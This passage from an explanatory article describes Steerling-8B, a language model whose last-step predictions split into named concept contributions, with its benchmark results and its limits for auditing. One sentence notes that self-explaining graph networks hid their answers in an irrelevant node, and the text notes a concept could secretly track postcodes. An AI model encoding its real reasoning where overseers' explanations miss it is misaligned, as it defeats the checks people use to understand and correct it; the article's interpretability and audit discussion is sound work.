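where $v_k$ is the direction that represents concept $k$, $a_k$ is how active the concept is, and $u$ is everything the named concepts don't cover. The score of word $y$ is $h^{\top}W_y$, where $W_y$ is a fixed set of weights for that word. It therefore splits exactly into one contribution per concept, $a_k\,v_k^{\top}W_y$, plus a remainder, $u^{\top}W_y$. Turning a concept down changes the output by a known amount at this step, so a user can test the explanation by intervening.

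The concepts came from an automated system that used more than 33,000 of them to label over a trillion tokens of text. The design also reduces the problem of testing the model on inputs unlike its training data. Training masks random words, so an evaluator can remove words the same way without creating a kind of input that was absent from training.

Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. In smaller models, whose training computing varied a thousandfold, adding concepts reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. The researchers' measures of interpretability improved with scale, including the share of each prediction that passed through the concepts.

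The exact sum covers only the last step. An ordinary transformer still computes how active each concept is, and the sum doesn't show why. If a bank used such a model, a concept labelled "unstable finances" could respond to postcodes, and the explanation would correctly report that the concept led to the refusal. The self-explaining graph networks that encoded their answers in an irrelevant node had a similar gap between what the classifier received and what the extractor had read. An influence could also go unnamed in the remainder $u$.

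The developer has to build the concept layer into the model during training and also chooses the labels. To check whether the concept labelled "unstable finances" responds to postcode, an outside auditor would need to run the model on texts that differ only in the postcode and compare the concept's activity.
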